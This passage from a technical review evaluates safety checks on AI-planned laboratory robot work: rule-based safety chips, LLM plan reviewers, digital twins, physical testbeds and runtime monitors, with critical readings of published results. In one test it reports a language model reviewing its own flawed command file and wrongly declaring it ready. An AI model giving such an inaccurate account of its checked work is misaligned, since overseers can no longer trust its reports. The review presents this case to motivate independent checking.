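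The planner proposes one action at a time. Before accepting it, the chip determines which facts the action would change and advances the automaton accordingly. If no continuation of the plan could then satisfy the rules, the chip blocks the action. A language model explains the violation, and the planner tries again with the explanation added to its instructions.

In one example, the robot has to reach the toilet, but it must enter the bedroom before the living room and the living room before the bathroom. The planner first proposes walking to the bathroom, and the chip blocks it. The planner next proposes the living room, and the chip blocks that too. The planner then sends the robot through the three rooms in the required order.

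When the planner marks a plan as finished, the chip checks for unmet obligations. Under the rule "close the fridge if you have opened it", for example, it catches a plan that ends with the fridge still open. The danger counter in DESPITE does not record this kind of omission.

SELP, the system by Wu and colleagues, intervenes earlier. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and SELP removes the words that would lead to a violation. Suppose the model is choosing a drone's next stop and gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, landmark B 0.19 and landmark D 0.04. The rules forbid visiting A before B, so SELP sets A's probability to zero and rescales the others, which gives B 0.76 and D 0.16. The model then chooses from the remaining options.

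This needs control over the model's word probabilities, which a laboratory has with an open model but usually not with a commercial one. Wu and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 2 7B, on tens of thousands of efficient plans that obeyed the rules. They tested it on 500 drone tasks and 500 block-sorting tasks for a robot arm. Each task had one to five rules.

| Method | Drone tasks completed within the rules | Block tasks completed within the rules | Average planning time, drone and blocks |
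|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 30.8% | 2 s, 4 s |
| Safety chip with GPT-4 | 84.4% | 73.2% | 28 s, 52 s |
| Exhaustive search, no language model | 84.6% | 74.0% | 141 s, 139 s |
| SELP without blocking | 80.8% | 69.6% | 3 s, 4 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 93.6% | 6 s, 8 s |

The search method failed only when it reached its 300-second time limit. The comparison with the safety chip gives SELP an advantage, because Wu and colleagues trained SELP's planner on the same types of task it was tested on, while GPT-4 had only a few examples. When they trained the planner on one type and tested it on the other, SELP scored 86.6% on the drone tasks, only slightly better than the safety chip, and 87.2% on the block tasks, still much better.

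SELP completed every drone task but broke the user's instructions in 4.8% of them, even though its software blocks every action that would violate the formula translated from those instructions. Many of these failures probably come from mistranslation, which makes the software enforce the wrong behaviour. In these tests, "safe" means only that the robot followed instructions about rooms and blocks, none of which involved a real hazard.

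### What a proof covers

When a model checker passes a program, it has proved that every run in its model follows the written rules, including unusual runs that a tester might never try. The proof does not cover a hazard that nobody wrote a rule for, such as the unbalanced centrifuge, or a rule that someone translated wrongly.

The proof also depends on the model being accurate. Yang, Raman and colleagues state that their chip needs perfect information about which facts are true and what each action changes. If a camera fails to detect a pedestrian, the robot may drive into that person even though it obeys its program exactly and the proof is valid.

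Physical details that the model leaves out can matter just as much. The pedestrian rule forbids the next movement command, but the model does not include braking distance, so the proof does not show that a moving robot will stop in time. A proof that a plan is safe also does not show that the experiment is scientifically valid, or that the plan reaches its goal unless the goal was among the requirements.

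An approver should therefore ask for the assumptions along with the proof, and ask which sensor or person is responsible for each one. Some assumptions are easy to confirm by looking, such as that the vial has no stopper at the start. If the proof assumes that the detector never misses a person, the laboratory would need another safeguard, such as a barrier, because no one can guarantee that.

### Language models as reviewers

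A language model can detect a missing step that no rule covers, which makes it attractive for reviewing plans. For each action in a plan, *VerifyLLM* gives the model that action, its neighbours and some facts from a temporal-logic version of the task. The model can keep, delete or move the action, or insert another before it. This repeats over the whole plan until a pass changes nothing. In a plan for making tea, for example, the model should detect that the robot pours twice and never adds a tea bag.

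The measured results are weaker than this example suggests. The test used 71 household instructions and measured how far each plan differed from a reference plan. With Claude as the reviewer, *VerifyLLM* left an average of 9.5 ordering errors per plan, compared with 16.8 for the best alternative method. But that alternative used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. With the same model, *VerifyLLM* left 15.1 ordering errors, so most of the improvement came from switching to Claude.

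Claude's review barely reduced the number of necessary actions missing from the plans, from an average of 10.3 to 10.2. This is disappointing, because finding missing steps is the main reason to use a language model here. The temporal logic also made little difference. Without it, ordering errors rose from 9.5 to 9.8.

The scoring is harsh because it compares plans position by position. One missing step near the start shifts every later step, and each of those can then count as an ordering error. A plan can also differ from the reference and still be good. But the scores do not measure safety, so they give an approver no reason to rely on this reviewer to catch hazards. Because the reviewer edits plans instead of just rejecting them, a validator should check the edited plan again.

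### Giving a language model explicit rules

The first layer of AEGIS, from Setty and colleagues at Argonne, uses a language model to check Python programs against written rules before they run on the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost liquid handler. A second layer monitors the run through a camera.

Its 22 rules mostly protect scientific validity. One rule covers the control in a PCR test, a well that contains no DNA and should give a negative result. If the robot uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for this control, it may carry DNA across and ruin the comparison. Another rule requires the robot to dispense the reference samples in a protein test from the weakest to the strongest, so that leftover liquid changes the next sample less. A program can break either rule and still run without errors in the manufacturer's simulator.

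The model receives the program, the rules and a short guide to the OT-2's commands. In one response, it identifies the type of experiment, checks the program against the rules, names the affected wells and gives a verdict. The model is useful because violations can be hard to see in the code. For instance, a loop may reuse a tip because of a default setting that does not appear in the loop.

Setty and colleagues tested five models on 24 programs, covering dilutions, PCR, protein tests, drug treatment of cells and general liquid transfers. They had put one fault into each of 13 programs. The other 11 were meant to be correct, but two turned out to have real faults, so the adjusted scores count 15 faulty programs and nine correct ones. They also tested each model without the rules, and tested simple pattern matching without a model.

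| Checker | F1 with rules | False alarms with rules | F1 without rules | False alarms without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.968 | 1 | 0.800 | 6 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (open) | 0.968 | 1 | 0.789 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.968 | 1 | 0.909 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.938 | 2 | 0.789 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.909 | 3 | 0.789 | 8 |
| Pattern matching, no model | 0.741 | 2 | – | – |

F1 combines missed faults and false alarms in one number:

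F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

With the rules, o4-mini found all 15 faulty programs and raised one false alarm, for an F1 of 30/31, or 0.968. Every model found all 13 injected faults, with or without the rules, so nearly all the differences between models come from false alarms. The exception is o4-mini without the rules, whose F1 of 0.800 with six false alarms implies that it found 14 of the 15 faulty programs. It probably missed one of the two faults that nobody had injected.

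The scores without rules are close to useless, although they seem high. A checker that rejected all 24 programs would find all 15 faults, raise nine false alarms and score 30/39, or 0.769. GPT-4o without rules scored 0.789 by rejecting every faulty program and all but one of the good ones, so its finding every injected fault is not impressive.

Pattern matching scored lower still. It missed five faults, four of which could be found only by following the code through loops or functions, and its F1 score implies two false alarms. The F1 scores alone would not show an approver that pattern matching accepted a third of the faulty programs while GPT-4o without rules accepted none, so a laboratory should ask for missed faults and false alarms to be reported separately.

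Supplying rules clearly helped four of the five models, but the test is too small to rank the models reliably when they have rules. With only nine good programs, one more false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by 11 percentage points, and a model that found all 15 faults could still have a true miss rate of up to about 18%. Each injected fault also broke one of the 22 rules the model was given, so the test does not measure how well AEGIS finds faults that its rules don't cover.

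In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 checked three programs that each contained two or three faults. It found all eight faults, cited the correct rule for each, and identified a further contamination they would cause. It could report all the problems in one pass, unlike a validator that stops at the first violation. The open Nemotron model took about 57 seconds per program and GPT-4o about six, but this difference hardly matters before an experiment that lasts hours.

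A laboratory could also run the model without the rules to get suggestions for new ones. Without the rules, four of the five models rejected at least six of the nine good programs, so an objection made this way should not block a plan by itself. But someone who knows the equipment could read the objections and add the good ones to the list of rules, which in AEGIS only requires editing a file. For example, a laboratory may be able to add a rule about the centrifuge's counterweight this way before the first unbalanced run.

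## Running a plan in a simulator or digital twin

Rules about doors and grippers rarely cover size or distance, so a plan can obey all of them and still include a movement there is no room for. In one experiment at Google, an AI agent planned to lower all eight pipette tips of a liquid handler into a trough of dye. The tips span at least 72.0 mm, but the trough is 71.2 mm long. VERID, the digital twin presented in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, rejected the move before the robot made it, and the agent revised its plan to use seven tips.

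A laboratory could write a rule for this trough, but it would need another for every combination of tool and container. A simulator works out the answer from the shapes of the objects. It can also test whether an arm can reach a position, whether it would hit something on the way, and whether the plate it is about to pick up is there.

### Building a digital twin

The twin that Hsu and colleagues built at Argonne for PRISM shows what the work involves:

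1. Import 3D models of the devices from manufacturers or public collections. At first these are only shapes that cannot move.
2. Add joints. The team measured where the real robots' joints are and put joints at the same points in the models.
3. Add collision shapes, the surfaces that the software uses to detect contact.
4. Measure the laboratory and place each model in the matching position in the simulation.
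5. Connect the software that controls the real laboratory.

For the last step, the team used MADSci, Argonne's control software, which normally sends commands to each robot through a small interface module. They replaced these modules with ones that send the commands to Omniverse, NVIDIA's 3D simulation software. The simulated robot moves and reports success or an error, and MADSci responds as it would in the real laboratory. The twin will therefore reveal mistakes in how MADSci orders its commands, but not mistakes in the modules for the real robots, because it doesn't use them.

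The Argonne robots move only between preset positions, so the team needed reliable collision detection when a robot picks up or puts down a plate, and did not aim for exact placement. A robot that plans its own path through a crowded bench would need a more exact digital twin.

In *Self-Building Labs*, an AI agent builds most of the digital twin from photographs. It looks for existing models of each device. If it finds none, it estimates the device's dimensions, builds a model from simple shapes, and adjusts it until the rendered images match the photographs. A camera on the robot's wrist then helps correct the positions. For an existing chemistry platform with published files, the agent built a twin and a model of 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes. The simulated devices accept the same commands as the real ones, and only the network address determines which devices receive them. A laboratory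 that uses this setup should ensure that a test run cannot reach the real equipment by mistake.

Errors in a digital twin's measurements can make a workable plan fail in simulation or an unworkable one succeed. *MATTERIX* (Darvish, Sohal and colleagues, 2026) describes a pouring test in which a beaker fell off the table in simulation because the simulated table was the wrong size. The real robot completed the task. A simulated table that was too large could instead hide a real fall.

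Some digital twins display a robot's work live but do not check its plan. In *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026), the twin mirrors a liquid-handling robot while it works, so that a remote expert can watch and stop the robot before its next movement. Someone approving a plan should find out whether the digital twin tests the plan beforehand or only displays the run.

### PRISM: from planning to repair

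Hsu and colleagues compared PRISM's four planning agents, introduced in the first section, with a single model that did everything. They tested both on qPCR, a version of PCR in which a dye glows as the DNA accumulates. Some prompts gave the exact volumes and positions, and others mainly gave the goal.

GPT-5 wrote a correct plan on the first attempt in three of the four settings and needed two rounds of correction in the fourth. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only with four agents and a detailed prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash never fully succeeded within three rounds, and further rounds made some plans worse. The comparison favours GPT-5 because it wrote the reference plan, although a biologist had validated that plan. Some of the other models' plans failed only because they did not follow the required sentence format.

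Hsu and colleagues' qPCR scores do not support their conclusion that four agents plan more accurately than one for most of the other models. Across the four other models and two kinds of prompt, the single model scored higher in five of eight comparisons and the four agents in two. Their results on Cell Painting, a longer procedure that stains cells with several fluorescent dyes, support the conclusion better. On that task, single models often left out reagents or put steps in the wrong order, while the four agents produced a consistent plan.

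The model that translates the English steps into robot commands receives a description of each robot's actions and peculiarities, and the format that MADSci requires. MADSci checks the file's fields, actions and arguments. The file then runs in the twin, which looks for these errors:

- unexpected collisions, ignoring intended contact such as a gripper closing on a plate
- an attempt to pick up a plate that is not there
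- an attempt to put down a plate when the robot is not holding one
- a position beyond the robot's reach or a movement its joints cannot make

When the twin detects an error, MADSci stops the run. The planner receives a plain-English message, such as one naming the two objects that collided, and writes a new file. This continues until a file runs without errors.

The table shows six models' F1 scores on the qPCR task. F1 here penalizes both missing and unnecessary commands, and a score of 1 means a perfect match to the correct file.

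| Model | Score of first file | Simulation runs until one passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 3, but without a necessary step |

Every model except GPT-5 failed to open the thermocycler, which heats and cools the samples, before inserting the plate, and later made the same mistake with the plate reader. After one error message, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected both mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the one in the message, so their next runs failed because of the other mistake.

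Flash-Lite's file passed the digital twin's check even though it lacked the step that peels the seal off the plate, the omission described in the first section. The twin did not catch the omission because a sealed plate fits into the reader just as well as an unsealed one. The model added the step only after a researcher wrote an error message by hand.

These results show that feedback from a simulator helps, but they don't show that the simulator has to be 3D. A symbolic validator with the precondition "device open" would have caught the most common mistake with much less computation. The study compares the twin with a model that reviews its own work, so it doesn't measure how much geometry adds to a good set of rules.

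### The test without simulation

For that comparison, Hsu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harder plan with a deliberate flaw. The plan ran two plates through the procedure one after the other and put both in the plate reader, which holds only one. The model's first file kept this conflict, left out the commands to open the devices, and turned plates the wrong way for some transfers.

The model then reviewed its own file without the simulator. In the first review, it detected the two plates in the reader and moved the first one to a transfer station, but the second plate had to pass through that station. In the second review, the model detected this conflict and sent the first plate back to the liquid handler. In the third, it reported that the file was ready, although the devices were still closed and the plates still faced the wrong way.

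The twin would have rejected this file. The test covers only one model and one plan, so it cannot show how often self-review fails. But it gives an approver reason to distrust a planner's statement that it has checked its work, because the model had just found two difficult conflicts and still missed simpler errors.

### What ran on real instruments

Hsu and colleagues ran a qPCR plan from PRISM on real instruments, with no human intervention between steps. The wells with DNA gave a strong signal, and the control wells stayed at baseline. The readings were consistent with those a scientist got by running the same test by hand. This is good evidence that the whole chain can work, though it comes from a short, standard procedure.

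An expert reviewed the Cell Painting plan, but nobody ran it because the laboratory has no automated plate washer or suitable imaging system. All six models' command files passed in the twin at the first attempt, apparently a better result than for qPCR. However, the twin does not simulate pipetting or washing, where most of the difficulty in Cell Painting lies, so passing is only weak evidence that the experiment would work.

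The models also interpreted one storage instruction differently. The instruction was to seal a plate and keep it at 4 °C indefinitely. GPT-5 put the plate in the incubator for 24 hours, while the others left it outside with a note for the researcher to arrange storage. Both versions passed, although a researcher who missed the note could lose the samples.

A researcher reviews every PRISM plan after it passes the simulation. The review has to come last because a model may damage the experiment when it changes the plan to fix a collision.

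### Letting the simulator choose the numbers

PRISM's twin accepts or rejects a finished plan, whereas an earlier method uses the simulator to search for one. In *Trust the PRoC3S*, Curtis, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a plan with some numbers left open, along with a range for each. Software then tried values from these ranges in a simulator until it found a combination that broke no constraint. The constraints, which the model never received, covered the arm's reach, collisions, whether a grasp would hold, and whether an object would stay where the robot put it.

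In an example from the paper, the robot has to put a green block in a bowl, but an orange block is on top of the green one. The model's first program picks up the green block and places it near the centre of the bowl, leaving open two numbers for the sideways offsets from the centre. The system tries many pairs of offsets in the simulator, but the gripper hits the orange block every time. The model then receives the most common violations, along with the action that led to them and where that action comes in the plan. Its second program first moves the orange block elsewhere on the table. This adds two open numbers for the block's new position, and the search starts again.

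The division of work makes sense because language models are poor at choosing many exact coordinates at once. Drawing a star takes at least five lines, each with a start and an end to specify. MIT CSAIL's *Teaching a robot its limits to complete open-ended tasks safely* reports that the method drew stars in eight of ten simulated attempts and did equally well with letters. The method also arranged blocks with a real robot arm.

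*Self-Building Labs* later used a similar search to fit equipment into a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for chemicals that air would spoil. Its software tested 10,000 combinations of an instrument's position and the angle at which the robot grasps a vial.

Curtis and colleagues' search returns the first combination of values that passes, even if the arm clears an obstacle by only a millimetre. An approver should have the software try slightly different positions around the chosen one, because the real objects will not be exactly where the simulator puts them. If the search finds nothing, the task may still be possible, because the software tries only a fixed number of values.

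### What different simulators model

| Simulator | What it models | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Opentrons's protocol simulator | Whether the robot's software can run the commands | What happens to the liquids; equipment around the robot |
| VERID | Volumes, tips, container sizes, elapsed time | Incomplete mixing; liquid that clings to tips |
| PRISM's twin | Reach, collisions, whether a plate is present | Liquids, reactions, living cells |
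| MATTERIX | Robots, liquids and powders, heat, simple reactions | Gas-phase reactions; precise chemistry |
| Household simulators such as VirtualHome | Where objects are; whether they are open or switched on | Chemical reactions |

VERID mostly tracks what each container holds, starting from the current contents and adding or subtracting volumes as the plan runs. It can therefore catch a well that would overflow, a tip that would draw air, or a transfer into a plate with its lid on.

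MATTERIX calculates more of the physics. It represents liquids and powders as particles and adds a separate program for heat, reactions and the functions of devices. In one simulated experiment, a robot places a beaker of ethanol and hydroiodic acid on a hotplate. The reaction starts when the solution reaches 30 °C, continues after the heater turns off, and stops when the solution cools. Because the software calculates the temperature throughout, a checker could also catch a temperature overshoot partway through a step, which the definitions in the second section miss.

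Household simulators offer a wider range of tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K, which *Labimus* (2026) cites, covers 1,000 everyday activities. Such simulators work well for checking, for example, whether a robot leaves the stove on, but a plan that mixes two cleaning products may pass the check unless someone has added a rule about them.

Several other laboratory simulators serve mainly to train and compare robots. *LabUtopia* (2025) has more than 100 scenes and 100 instruments, and its 30 tasks include chemical reactions. According to *LabDex* (2026), Chemistry3D displays reactions as they happen, and AutoBio models biological instruments and transparent materials, which robots often have trouble seeing. *Pipette* (2026) notes that simulation of biological laboratories is still less developed than simulation of chemistry or industrial assembly. A laboratory could borrow device models from these collections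 but would still have to match them to its own room.

### Virtual teaching laboratories

A virtual teaching laboratory lets students practise on simulated instruments, so it already needs a description of what each instrument does and which actions make sense. It could therefore also be used to test generated plans without risking equipment. One example is Onlabs, a 3D laboratory at the Hellenic Open University. Adding an activity to Onlabs requires a written scenario, photographs and video, 3D modelling, programming and testing.

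Karpodinis and Kalles (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-Generated Procedural Knowledge for Virtual Laboratory Planning*, tried to reduce this work by having a language model supply the rules. For each object, the model generated 250 examples, each with an action, the state before and after it, and a judgement of whether the action was valid. A program then looked for conditions that separated the valid examples from the invalid ones. For the electronic pipette, the program found that drawing up water requires an open bottle, an empty pipette and the power on.

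The model's judgements were sometimes wrong. In 13 of 20 examples, it judged that the pipette would fail to pour water into a flask that already contained some. The program discards cases with such mixed evidence, but it cannot detect mistakes the model makes consistently. For the magnetic stirrer, the evidence was incomplete for 26 of the 31 ordering rules.

In an early test of repair, Karpodinis and Kalles put six ordering errors into a correct 30-step procedure. Their software rearranged the steps to satisfy a set of ordering rules while staying close to the flawed version. The longest series of steps in the correct relative order grew from 24 to 28. The repaired procedure satisfied every ordering rule in the test but still differed from the correct one, so the rules did not fully determine the order. A person had to match the rules to the steps.

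These tests did not run any plan in the 3D laboratory, so teaching laboratories remain a promising but unproven way to test plans. The laboratories' rules would be more trustworthy if they came from the teachers, because a planner and a checker that rely on the same model may share its mistakes.

### How a plan can pass and then fail

The change from eight pipette tips to seven solved the geometric problem but caused a dosing error. Seven tips mixed the dye in the trough while the eighth stayed dry outside it. A film of dye stayed inside the wet tips and washed into the next wells, adding about 41% to the intended amount. The eighth tip delivered the right amount but seemed faulty because its wells were paler than the rest. The new plan had passed VERID's simulation because the simulation does not model liquid clinging to a tip. The agent found the cause by leaving the first tip dry instead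 of the eighth, after which the first tip's wells were the pale ones.

Poor mixing caused a larger error in another of VERID's tests. The plan diluted dyes in 11 steps, each meant to halve the concentration. For three of the four dyes, the real robot reduced it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5, because dense dye stayed at the bottom of each well, where the tip drew up the next sample. If a factor of 1.45 held for all 11 steps, the final solution would be about 60 times weaker than the first, instead of 2,048 times. In a drug test, the cells in the last well would receive over 30 times the intended dose. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed the mixing, the average factors were between 1.92 and 1.99.

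Simulated reactions depend on information that chemists supply. In MATTERIX's test with iodide and hydrogen peroxide, the reaction finished sooner in the simulation than in the beaker, so a plan that relied on the simulated time would move to the next step too early. An unexpected reaction may not appear in the simulation at all. For example, bleach and an ammonium salt can release toxic vapour in the waste carboy from the second section, but MATTERIX could not show this because it does not simulate gas-phase reactions. A rule against combining the two chemicals would be a better safeguard than a more detailed simulation of the pouring.

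Experiments with living cells can fail in further ways. Cell Painting requires gentle washing so that the cells stay attached to the plate. PRISM's digital twin does not simulate cells, so a plan that would wash them all away in the lab would still pass as long as the robots did not collide.

PRISM's twin also leaves out people. It tests robots against each other and the equipment, but a researcher may walk up to the bench or move a plate between the test and the run. Adding simulated people would help find dangerous situations, but it could not predict where a real person will stand. *Self-Building Labs* therefore also limits the robots' speed and stops them when force sensors detect unexpected contact.

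Even ordinary handling is less reliable on a real robot than in simulation. When Darvish and colleagues moved tasks from MATTERIX to a real robot, it picked up and placed a beaker correctly in 9 of 12 trials and poured water successfully in 9 of 10. The three pick-and-place failures had several causes, including camera calibration errors and size differences between the real and simulated objects. The one pour failed because the robot misjudged the beaker's position. The robot poured 59.6 ml on average, close to the 61.3 ml in simulation, but the real amounts varied almost twice as much. A plan that leaves just enough room in the receiving beaker could therefore pass in simulation but overflow the beaker on some real runs.

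### Fidelity, cost and speed

A more detailed simulator catches more of these failures, but it takes longer to build and usually longer to run. VERID skips through incubations and waiting times so that an agent can try many versions of a plan, while PRISM's simulated robots move at the speed of real ones. How much the added detail slows a simulator depends on what is being modeled. Heat transfer slowed MATTERIX by only about 3% when it ran thousands of simple scenes at once, but Darvish and colleagues still describe the computation needed to simulate long experiments as a challenge. Developing a workflow without a simulator can also take a long time. Some of the same researchers spent three years building an earlier robotic workflow entirely in the real laboratory.

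Modeling one important process well is often better than making the whole simulated room more realistic. The agent in *Self-Building Labs* used sensor measurements to calibrate its model of liquid moving through tubes. In 12 new tests lasting 5 to 10 minutes each, the liquid arrived within 1.4 seconds of the predicted time. That is accurate enough to plan when to start a pump. But the tests used one solvent with no reaction, so a laboratory would have to repeat them for a thicker liquid.

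For most plans, it makes sense to check them against the rules first, then run a fast check of volumes and container sizes, and then use the 3D twin. Detailed physics simulation is worth the effort for steps where a small error would be dangerous or ruin the result. If a step depends on a process that no available simulator models well, the laboratory will probably learn more from a trial with water or dye than from a better simulation.

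A pass also applies only to the plan and starting state that the simulator tested. *Safe-SDL* proposes reserving the equipment and recording its state before each simulation, so that nothing changes before the real run. VERID rechecks a plan against the current state just before sending it to the robot. In *Self-Building Labs*, the agent ran a program of 236 commands in the Opentrons simulator and recorded a hash, a digital fingerprint of the file. The laboratory's software would refuse to run the program if anyone had changed any command.

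## Trying a plan on a testbed and monitoring its execution

A laboratory can use a fingerprint of the program file to ensure that it runs the same program it simulated, but the equipment may still behave differently than the simulator assumed. The laboratory can reduce this risk by first trying the plan on hardware that is cheap to replace, then monitoring the real run closely enough to stop it if something goes wrong.

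### From simulator to testbed to laboratory

Wattoo and colleagues test programs first in a simulator, then on a testbed, and finally in the Hein Lab. They needed these stages partly to test their checker, RABIT. To test whether RABIT stops a robot arm from entering a closed dosing device, someone has to command the arm to move into the closed door, and the arm will hit the door if RABIT has a bug. The collision would only dent cardboard on the testbed, but it could break an expensive instrument in the Hein Lab.

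| | Simulator | Testbed | Real laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of testing | High | Medium | Low |
| Precision and quality of the devices | Low | Medium | High |
| Accuracy of the results | Low | Medium | High |
| Risk of damage | Low | Medium | High |

The team assigned these ratings by judgement rather than measurement. The simulator builds on software from the arm's manufacturer, which reproduces the arm accurately but leaves out the equipment around it. The team added each device as a box, so the simulator may reject movements that would clear the rounded top of a centrifuge, which is roughly dome-shaped.

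The testbed's arms, a ViperX and a Ned2, are educational models with six joints each, like the Hein Lab's arm. The five cardboard or toy devices around them include a dosing device, a hotplate and a thermoshaker, which heats and shakes vials. A toy hotplate can show whether the arm puts a vial in the right place, but not whether its solvent boils.

### What the testbed revealed

The simulator models a single moving arm, so the team used the testbed for plans with two arms. In one test, a collaborator changed a script so that Ned2 moved towards the vial grid while ViperX was still above it. The arms collided, and RABIT gave no warning. Each arm has its own coordinate system, and converting both to a shared one left an average error of 3 cm, which is too large for work with small vials.

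The team decided to keep the arms apart instead. Either one arm stays parked while the other moves, or a software wall divides the bench and each arm stays on its own side. Systopia's third workflow is divided this way, with ViperX taking vials to the thermoshaker and Ned2 serving the dosing device and the hotplate. Neither arrangement would let one arm hand a vial directly to the other, so a plan that needs such a transfer would have to pass the vial through the grid.

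The testbed also revealed that RABIT's representation of the arm did not include the length of an object in the gripper. The collaborator lowered a height coordinate in the script from 0.10 to 0.08, which directed the arm into the platform. RABIT raised an alarm when the gripper was empty, but when the gripper held a vial, the vial hit the platform before any alarm. After the team corrected the mistake, RABIT detected such collisions.

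The arm's own software caused another problem. When the script sent ViperX to a position it could not reach, the arm skipped the command without reporting an error. This can be dangerous if the skipped position was meant to take the arm around an obstacle, because the arm will then go straight to the next position. Ned2 stops with an error in the same situation. RABIT did not detect the skipped command on the testbed but raised an alarm when the team replayed the script in the simulator, which tests the arm's path against the other devices. Replaying the script in the simulator is therefore worthwhile when the testbed behaves unexpectedly. The laboratory should also find out how its own arm responds to a position it cannot reach, since the two arms on this testbed responded differently.

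### How RABIT checks a running plan

In the Hein Lab, RABIT works as an execution monitor. Tracing software intercepts each command in the experiment's script, and RABIT then follows these steps:

1. Before the first command, read the status of every device and store it as the current state.
2. Take the next command and test its preconditions against the current state. If one does not hold, stop the experiment and report an invalid command.
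3. If the command moves an arm, use the simulator to test the path for collisions. If no simulator is available, test only whether the destination is free.
4. Calculate the state that the command should produce.
5. Send the command to the device.
6. Read the status of the devices again. If it differs from the expected state, stop and report a malfunction.
7. Store the actual state as the current state and return to step 2.

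A check of the written plan cannot include step 6. If the dosing device's door jams while the repaired example plan is running, RABIT stops at this step, before the next command sends the arm into the glass. It would still not detect an empty gripper.

Testing paths in the simulator raises RABIT's delay from about 0.03 seconds per command to about 2 seconds, so commands take more than twice as long as without RABIT. Most of this delay comes from the simulator's graphical interface, which Wattoo and colleagues plan to bypass. Until then, a laboratory could test the paths in advance and run only the fast checks during the experiment, provided nobody moves the equipment in between.

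### Watching between commands

RABIT reads the devices' status after each command, so it could miss a flask that overheats during a long wait. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes a monitor that keeps running while the robot waits. Its example has three limits: the temperature T must not exceed T_max, the contact force F must not exceed F_max, and the distance d between the robot and protected glassware must not fall below d_min. The monitor divides the margin for each limit by a fixed scale, s, so that it can compare degrees with newtons and centimetres. It then takes the smallest result:

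m = min{ (T_max − T) / s_T, (F_max − F) / s_F, (d − d_min) / s_d }

Suppose the temperature limit is 70 °C, the flask is at 66 °C and the scale is 10 °C, so the temperature margin is 0.4. If the force margin is 0.6 and the distance margin is 0.5, m is 0.4. The monitor blocks further commands and starts a safe response when m falls below a small positive threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, it would act as soon as the flask passed 69 °C. It does the same if a reading is outdated or the connection is lost, since neither shows that the flask is still safe.

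The monitor would catch the temperature overshoot that a check of the states between actions misses, but only if the sensor takes readings often enough. A reading every 30 seconds could miss a short spike. The monitor is still a proposal, and the paper lists testing on hardware as future work.

Some failures show up only in the experiment's results. The agent in *La Agente Óptima* ran chemistry experiments overnight, with a measurement roughly every hour. A supervising program was set to halt the series after five consecutive results with no yield or no detectable signal. The first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, which could mean that the reaction had made no product or that the analysis had missed it. Waiting for five such results keeps the program from halting the series after one reaction that really made no product, but it also means a broken instrument could waste about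 five hours of work and materials.

### A camera on a pipetting robot

The Opentrons OT-2 has no pressure sensors, so Setty and colleagues gave AEGIS a second layer that monitors the robot through an ordinary webcam and can pause the run.

For each well, AEGIS selects four frames: when the pipette draws up liquid, when it carries the liquid, when it dispenses, and just afterwards. A small image-recognition model finds the tip, and the software crops each frame to 48 by 48 grey pixels. The four images together give 9,216 numbers, written as x. The software then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find 15 patterns that capture most of the variation among 26 normal sequences. It rebuilds each new sequence from these patterns as closely as it can, which gives x̂, and measures the remaining difference:

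anomaly score = ‖x − x̂‖²

The score is the sum of the squared differences between the real and rebuilt pixels. A normal sequence should score low. If liquid is still in the tip after dispensing, the patterns usually reproduce the images poorly and the score rises. The method needs no examples of failures for training, which is useful because failures are rare and hard to stage.

Lighting and camera position change between sessions, so during a live run AEGIS adjusts to the first six wells, which it treats as normal. It calculates their median anomaly score and the median distance from that score. Later wells pass without further checks if their scores are within 0.7 times that distance of the median. All others go to Claude Opus 4.7, a vision-language model, which assesses the four images from a sceptical, a routine and an expert point of view. AEGIS pauses the robot if any of the three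 assessments is a fail, but never because of the anomaly score alone.

Setty and colleagues first tested the score without the vision-language model, on recorded wells from plates they had left out of training. It flagged 23 of 36 planted failures (64%) and 6 of 10 normal wells (60%), so at this setting it hardly distinguished between them. The reported F1 of 0.71 is misleading, because flagging all 46 wells would have scored 0.88.

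The scores are more informative than this result suggests. A randomly chosen failure had about an 80% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal well, so a better threshold might help considerably. The score detected large errors more reliably than small ones. It detected all three cases in which the pipette dispensed a quarter of the liquid, but only one of the three in which it dispensed three-quarters. It also detected one of six air bubbles.

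The team then planted failures in live runs, with five runs for each condition. They compared the normal arrangement with one in which the vision-language model examined every well after the first six.

| Planted failure | Liquid | Found when the model checks flagged wells | Found when the model checks every well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the liquid stays in the tip | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
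| Part of the liquid stays in the tip | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Part of the liquid stays in the tip | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| The tip never fills | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| The tip is missing | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested |

The results with water are the most worrying, because many laboratory liquids are just as clear. Water in a transparent tip is almost invisible from the side, and the model detected only one failure, with low confidence and the wrong label. AEGIS also wrongly paused one water run because of a normal well. A sharper camera would help somewhat, but Setty and colleagues suggest photographing the plate from above to measure how much liquid reached each well.

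Checking every well with the model is not always better, because a tip that never filled looks the same after dispensing as one that emptied properly, and the model tended to classify both as properly emptied. The anomaly score can use the earlier frame, in which the tip should be full.

The team estimates that using the model costs \$1.63 per 96-well plate if it checks only flagged wells and \$10.33 if it checks every well. The lower estimate assumes that about 16% of wells are flagged. That share may be too low, because the range for passing wells is so narrow that it normally excludes at least three of the six wells used to define it. For most experiments, even \$10.33 would probably be small compared with the cost of a ruined plate, so cost is a poor reason to skip the fuller check with coloured liquids.

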